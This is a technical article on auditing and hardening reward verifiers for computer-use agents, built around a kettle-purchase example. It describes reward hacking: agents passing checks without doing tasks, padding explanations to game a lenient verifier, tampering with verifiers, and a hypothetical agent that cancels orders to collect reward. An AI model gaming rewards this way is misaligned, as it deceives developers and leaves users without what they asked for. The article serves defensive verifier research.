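Some verdicts depend on what the developer wants. The verifier in *Gaia2* requires the agent to use each state-changing tool exactly as often as the reference solution does, so it would fail the agent that corrected its basket. *Gaia2* presents this as an advantage, because it separates an agent that gets things right the first time from one that makes a mistake and fixes it. For someone who just wants a kettle, the corrected basket does no harm. Either verdict is reasonable, but the developer should write down the expected one before running the check, to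 avoid the temptation to change it to match the verifier's output.

A coded check needs to run only once on each case, because it gives the same verdict every time. A model judge may not. When Shi and colleagues gave their judge three identical copies of one piece of work, it returned scores of 0.0, 0.125 and 0.175. If a judge correctly fails a shortcut in all of *n* independent trials, the highest false-pass rate *f* that is still plausible at the 95% level satisfies

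(1 − *f*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Nine trials can rule out a rate above 30%, the limit for the ordinary kettle purchase, but it takes 149 to rule out a rate above 2%, the limit for the hardest one. The trials should also vary the product, price and layout, because otherwise they measure only how consistently the judge treats one set of screenshots.

### How existing work builds near misses

*Gaia2* makes test cases by altering correct solutions. The researchers changed a task's reference sequence of actions, sometimes in ways they knew would keep it valid and sometimes in ways they knew would break it, and confirmed that the verifier's verdict changed only when it should. For the kettle, choosing the card before entering the address would keep the sequence valid, but raising the quantity to two would break it.

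*Gaia2* acknowledges that such tests catch only behaviour that somebody anticipated, and that the altered sequences may not resemble anything a real agent would do. The researchers therefore also labelled 450 real runs by hand. The verifier's results matched the labels on 98% of them, and 99% of the runs it passed were real successes. A language model given all the criteria in a single prompt matched the labels on 72%, and only 53% of the runs it passed were real successes. But the runs came from agents built on various existing models, none of them trained against the verifier.

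*ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has 2,910 short tasks covering 97 kinds of web control, such as date pickers and sliders. Each task's specification lists near misses, which are wrong states close to the correct one that must not count as success. In one task, the page shows three similar tables. The agent must filter only the invoices table to show late payments in euros, then press that table's "Apply" button. It fails if it filters a different table or sets the right filters without applying them.

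Requiring changes to be committed catches a common fault. Guan and colleagues sorted 8,864 failed runs by cause and attributed 11.6% to a missing commit or confirmation and 11.2% to picking the wrong target. An agent that stops at the kettle's review page makes the first mistake, and one that clicks on the copper listing makes the second. A person also completed every task twice before it entered the benchmark, so the checks are unlikely to reject the normal way of doing a task.

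*CUA-GYM* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents 32,112 training tasks for computer-use agents. One model built two copies of each environment, one untouched and one with the task already done. Another model wrote the reward program from the task description. It could inspect both environments, but not the scripts that built them. When a single model did both jobs, its reward program tended to re-check the construction steps instead of testing whether the task was done.

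The reward program had to give exactly 0 to the untouched copy and exactly 1 to the solved one. An automatic scan rejected programs that gave points just because a file existed or reported success without testing anything. The two models had up to five rounds to meet these conditions. A panel of language models then removed about 3,100 tasks, and trial runs by a strong agent removed another 1,278 that appeared unsolvable or trivial. Together, the panel and trial runs removed about 12% of the tasks that had passed the earlier tests.

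However, the untouched and solved environments are the two easiest cases. Even a loose program that accepts any new order containing the words "Hallam K2" would score both correctly. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some checks in their data may still be too loose. Training on these rewards still taught real skills, raising the smaller of two models from 54.5% to 62.1% on OSWorld-Verified and from 40.8% to 44.5% on WebArena, whose sites were not in the training data.

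In *OpenComputer*, Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that tests written in advance miss many errors. They built checking programs for 33 desktop applications and tested each one against the running application, using states it should accept and states it should reject. They then had an agent attempt 450 simple tasks and compared the programs' verdicts with those of a language model. The two disagreed on 159 tasks. In 76 of these, about 17% of all runs, the checking program was at fault, even though the programs had already passed their own tests.

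An automatic repair process fixed 68 of the 76 errors. On 120 tasks that people had also judged, agreement between the programs and the people rose from 85.2% to 94.1%. But the method investigates only disagreements between the program and the language model, so it would miss a case where both accept a confirmation page with no order behind it.

### Injected faults and impossible tasks

A developer can use the method in *WAREX* to build the case in which the page never loads. A program called a proxy sits between the agent and the website and can delay or replace the response from a chosen address without changing the site's server. For the kettle, the proxy would let the order through and then replace the confirmation page with an error message, so the shop would have a real order that the agent had never seen confirmed.

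*WAREX* used such faults to test agents, not verifiers. On 660 WebArena tasks, an agent built on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, succeeded 12.4% of the time without faults, 3.7% with network errors and 5.3% with server errors. Telling the agent to refresh the page after an error raised its success rate to 7.1% with network errors and 9.0% with server errors. At a checkout, however, refreshing may send the order again. The verifier should pass an agent that opens the order history instead and finds the kettle there.

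Impossible tasks also test the agent. The table's sold-out case tests only whether the verifier accepts a false claim that is already in the saved episode. If a live agent attempts the purchase in a shop with no K2 in stock, the test is whether the agent admits that it couldn't buy one. *Gaia2* has 160 scenarios that are impossible, contradictory or ambiguous, and one of its examples is a request to buy an out-of-stock item. The instructions explicitly ask the agent to complete whatever is clear and then tell the user about the problem.

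Developers should report the agent's results on impossible tasks separately from the verifier's results on cases built to fool it. An honest agent never gives the verifier a false claim to accept, so results on impossible tasks can be good even when the verifier is weak.

Wang and colleagues removed tasks that their strong agent never solved, reasoning that they were probably impossible. That is sensible for training data, but the removed tasks can't serve as a set of impossible tasks, since some were probably just hard. If the kettle's stock is set to zero, the task is known to be impossible, so a developer can count false passes during training without inspecting any episodes. The count misses tricks that need the K2 to be in stock, such as buying two.

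### Using agents to attack the verifier

Developers can also have AI agents search for failures nobody has thought of. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, did this for programming and command-line tasks. They asked three models to find ways of passing 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks without completing them. The models succeeded on 409, or 22%, without access to the verifiers' code.

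The researchers then built an automatic process for repairing verifiers:

1. Move the verifier to a separate environment and copy across only the files it has to examine, so that the agent can't tamper with the verifier itself.
2. Give an attacking agent the verifier's code and ask it to earn the reward without doing the task. A judge confirms that any success was really a cheat.
3. Have a repairing agent change the verifier, or the list of files that it receives, to block the attack.
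4. Test the change against honest work, and send it back if it fails.
5. Attack the repaired version, and repeat for up to 15 rounds.

Step 4 protects honest work in three ways. A reviewer rejects any change that weakens the checks or alters the task. Every saved legitimate solution must still pass. An agent that has seen neither the verifier nor a solution must be able to do the task from scratch. In one case, all 11 saved solutions still passed after a repair, and only the fresh attempt revealed that the repair had left out a file that a new and equally valid solution needed.

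A fairly weak model, GPT-5.6-Luna, ran this process on 102 tasks from the benchmark Terminal Bench, and stronger models then attacked the results. The table shows the share of Claude Opus 5's attempts that succeeded.

| Version of the verifier | Honest attempts | Attacks without hints | Attacks with the verifier's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 99.3% |
| Moved to a separate environment | 94.4% | 30.1% | 96.1% |
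| After 2 rounds of repair | 92.8% | 18.3% | 76.8% |
| After 5 rounds | 91.8% | 13.1% | 72.9% |
| After 10 rounds | 91.5% | 12.7% | 67.0% |
| After 15 rounds | 91.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% |

Moving the verifier stopped more than half of the attacks by agents without access to its code, but hardly any by agents with access. Only repeated repairs to the verifier stopped more of the latter, and even the final version missed 63.1% of them. A developer who trains a shopping agent should therefore not give the agent access to the verifier's code.

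The attacker in the loop needed access to the code. When Zeng and colleagues withheld it, the finished verifiers still let through 91.2% of the attacks Opus 5 made with access to the code. Repeating the cycle of attack and repair also helped, since collecting up to 15 attacks and then making a single repair left that rate at 72.5% at best.

Without the protections for honest work, attacks with the code succeeded slightly less often, at 57.5%, but honest attempts succeeded only 71.2% of the time. This would be a bad trade for the kettle agent, because rejecting real purchases also lowers the false-pass rate at which training still works.

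To adapt the process to the kettle, a developer would give an attacking agent the check's code and ask it to earn a pass in the training shop without a proper purchase. The four successes in the table of cases would be the saved solutions, and after each repair a fresh agent would have to buy a kettle in the normal way. Zeng and colleagues leave using hardened verifiers in reinforcement learning to future work. An agent in training doesn't have the code, but it gets thousands of attempts and a reward after each one, so the 12.1% may understate what it would find.

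### Auditing a verifier before training against it

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* examines whether tests on prepared cases can predict the results of training. This requires knowing the true quality of every model output, so the researchers used a small artificial task. A rule-based program allows or blocks an action based on ten features, such as the tool involved and the user's role. A language model has to explain each decision by naming the features that caused it. There are only 124,416 combinations of feature values, so a computer can identify the features that caused each decision and score any explanation exactly.

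The audit takes place before any training. The researchers wrote explanations of known quality, some accurate and some padded with irrelevant features, and had each verifier score them. They calculated the selection error, or how often the verifier prefers the worse of two explanations, counting a tie as half an error. They also recorded whether the verifier's scores were too high on average ("optimistic") or too low ("pessimistic").

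The selection error is easy to work out for a verifier that only passes or fails episodes. Suppose that it misses a share *m* of real purchases and wrongly passes a share *f* of failures. For a pair made up of one real purchase and one failure,

selection error = *mf* + ½[*f*(1 − *m*) + *m*(1 − *f*)] = (*m* + *f*)/2.

The term *mf* covers pairs in which the verifier gets both episodes wrong, and the bracket covers ties. A check that passes any episode with a confirmation page wrongly passes five of the nine failures in the table of cases and wrongly fails one of the four successes. Its selection error is 0.40, not much better than the 0.50 of a coin toss. The before-and-after check of the shop's database, run as soon as the agent stops, gets only the late-cancellation and address-book cases wrong, so its selection error is 0.18. Waiting ten minutes and allowing the address-book change would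 reduce the error to zero on these cases.

In the paper's experiments, training on the exact verifier raised the model's true score from 0.731 to 0.871 on average. One optimistic verifier, with a selection error of 0.208, checked only that the named features were enough to determine the decision, so it did not penalize naming extra ones. The model learned to pad its explanations, in one example naming eight features when only three mattered. By the end of training, the verifier's average score was 0.940, but the true score had fallen to 0.667. A kettle check that required at least one K2 would have the same weakness.

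Another verifier checked only whether the model stated the right decision, and its selection error was 0.504. The model nearly always got the decision right, so almost every attempt received full marks and the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps. When the verifier randomly misread each feature 15% of the time, the true score also ended low, at 0.678 in one run and 0.648 in another, about the same as with the padded explanations.

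Across the experiments, the loss of true score followed a rough formula,

loss ≈ β × selection error × share of training steps that taught something,

where β was 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. The researchers fitted this formula after the runs, and in a second implementation β came out at only 0.57 and 0.18. Optimistic verifiers still did more harm for a given selection error, but the size of the loss didn't carry over. The original experiments put it at about 0.22 for the verifier that rewarded padding, while ten later runs put it between 0.02 and 0.10, and the researchers couldn't explain the difference. They also trained no model with more than about four billion parameters. An audit of this kind can therefore indicate which verifiers are dangerous, but not how much damage they will do.

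The audit corrected the researchers' wrong guess that the model being trained would exploit a language model used as a judge. They had expected this because the judge's scores were too high at the start of training, but the audit found a selection error of only 0.090 and a slight tendency to score too low. Training on the judge raised the true score to 0.865, almost as high as with the exact verifier.

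The paper advises developers to choose a pessimistic verifier if they can't have an accurate one. They should also look at the individual cases, because the selection error gives a false pass on last week's order no more weight than one on a refused card, even though the agent can reopen that order at any time.

### What the list leaves out

Attacking agents find failures that people overlook, but they don't find them all. Across the three task collections that Zeng and colleagues hardened, Claude Opus 5 could initially exploit 295 tasks without hints. After hardening, at least one of three attempts to exploit the task still succeeded on 94 of them.

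An agent might also learn to game the downstream signals by placing a real order, waiting for the order email and pending charge, and then cancelling. Nobody seems to have reported a shopping agent doing this, and an agent asked to buy a single kettle would gain nothing by it. Cancelling could increase its reward if it had to make several purchases from a limited balance. Suppose a user wants ten $38 items, the card has a limit of $100, and each purchase earns a reward of 1 as soon as its charge is pending. An agent that keeps its orders can buy two items and earn 2. If the shop releases the money as soon as an order is cancelled, an agent that cancels each order after its charge appears can earn 10, and the user gets nothing.

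The remedy is to wait until the orders can no longer be cancelled, then reward only those still active. A training shop's simulated clock makes this quick, but on a live shop it could take days.

Testing the verifier throughout training helps catch exploits the developer didn't foresee. When an audit of passed episodes finds a false pass, the developer adds it to the test cases, fixes the verifier and reruns every case, including those where the agent really completed the task. Training then resumes, preferably from a checkpoint saved before the exploit spread.

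*Gaia2* did part of this when it added its style check. Zeng and colleagues suggest running their process alongside training so that the repairs keep up as the agent becomes more capable. Shi and colleagues recommend combining automatic searches for flaws with human review.

A new case should go into the list in several versions, with different products, prices and pages, because a repair may block one example without fixing the underlying weakness. In one of Zeng and colleagues' programming tasks, the attacker found a new way around each of several successive repairs. It also helps to withhold some versions from the person or model repairing the verifier. If the repaired check handles the versions it was built around but fails on the others, the repair was too narrow.
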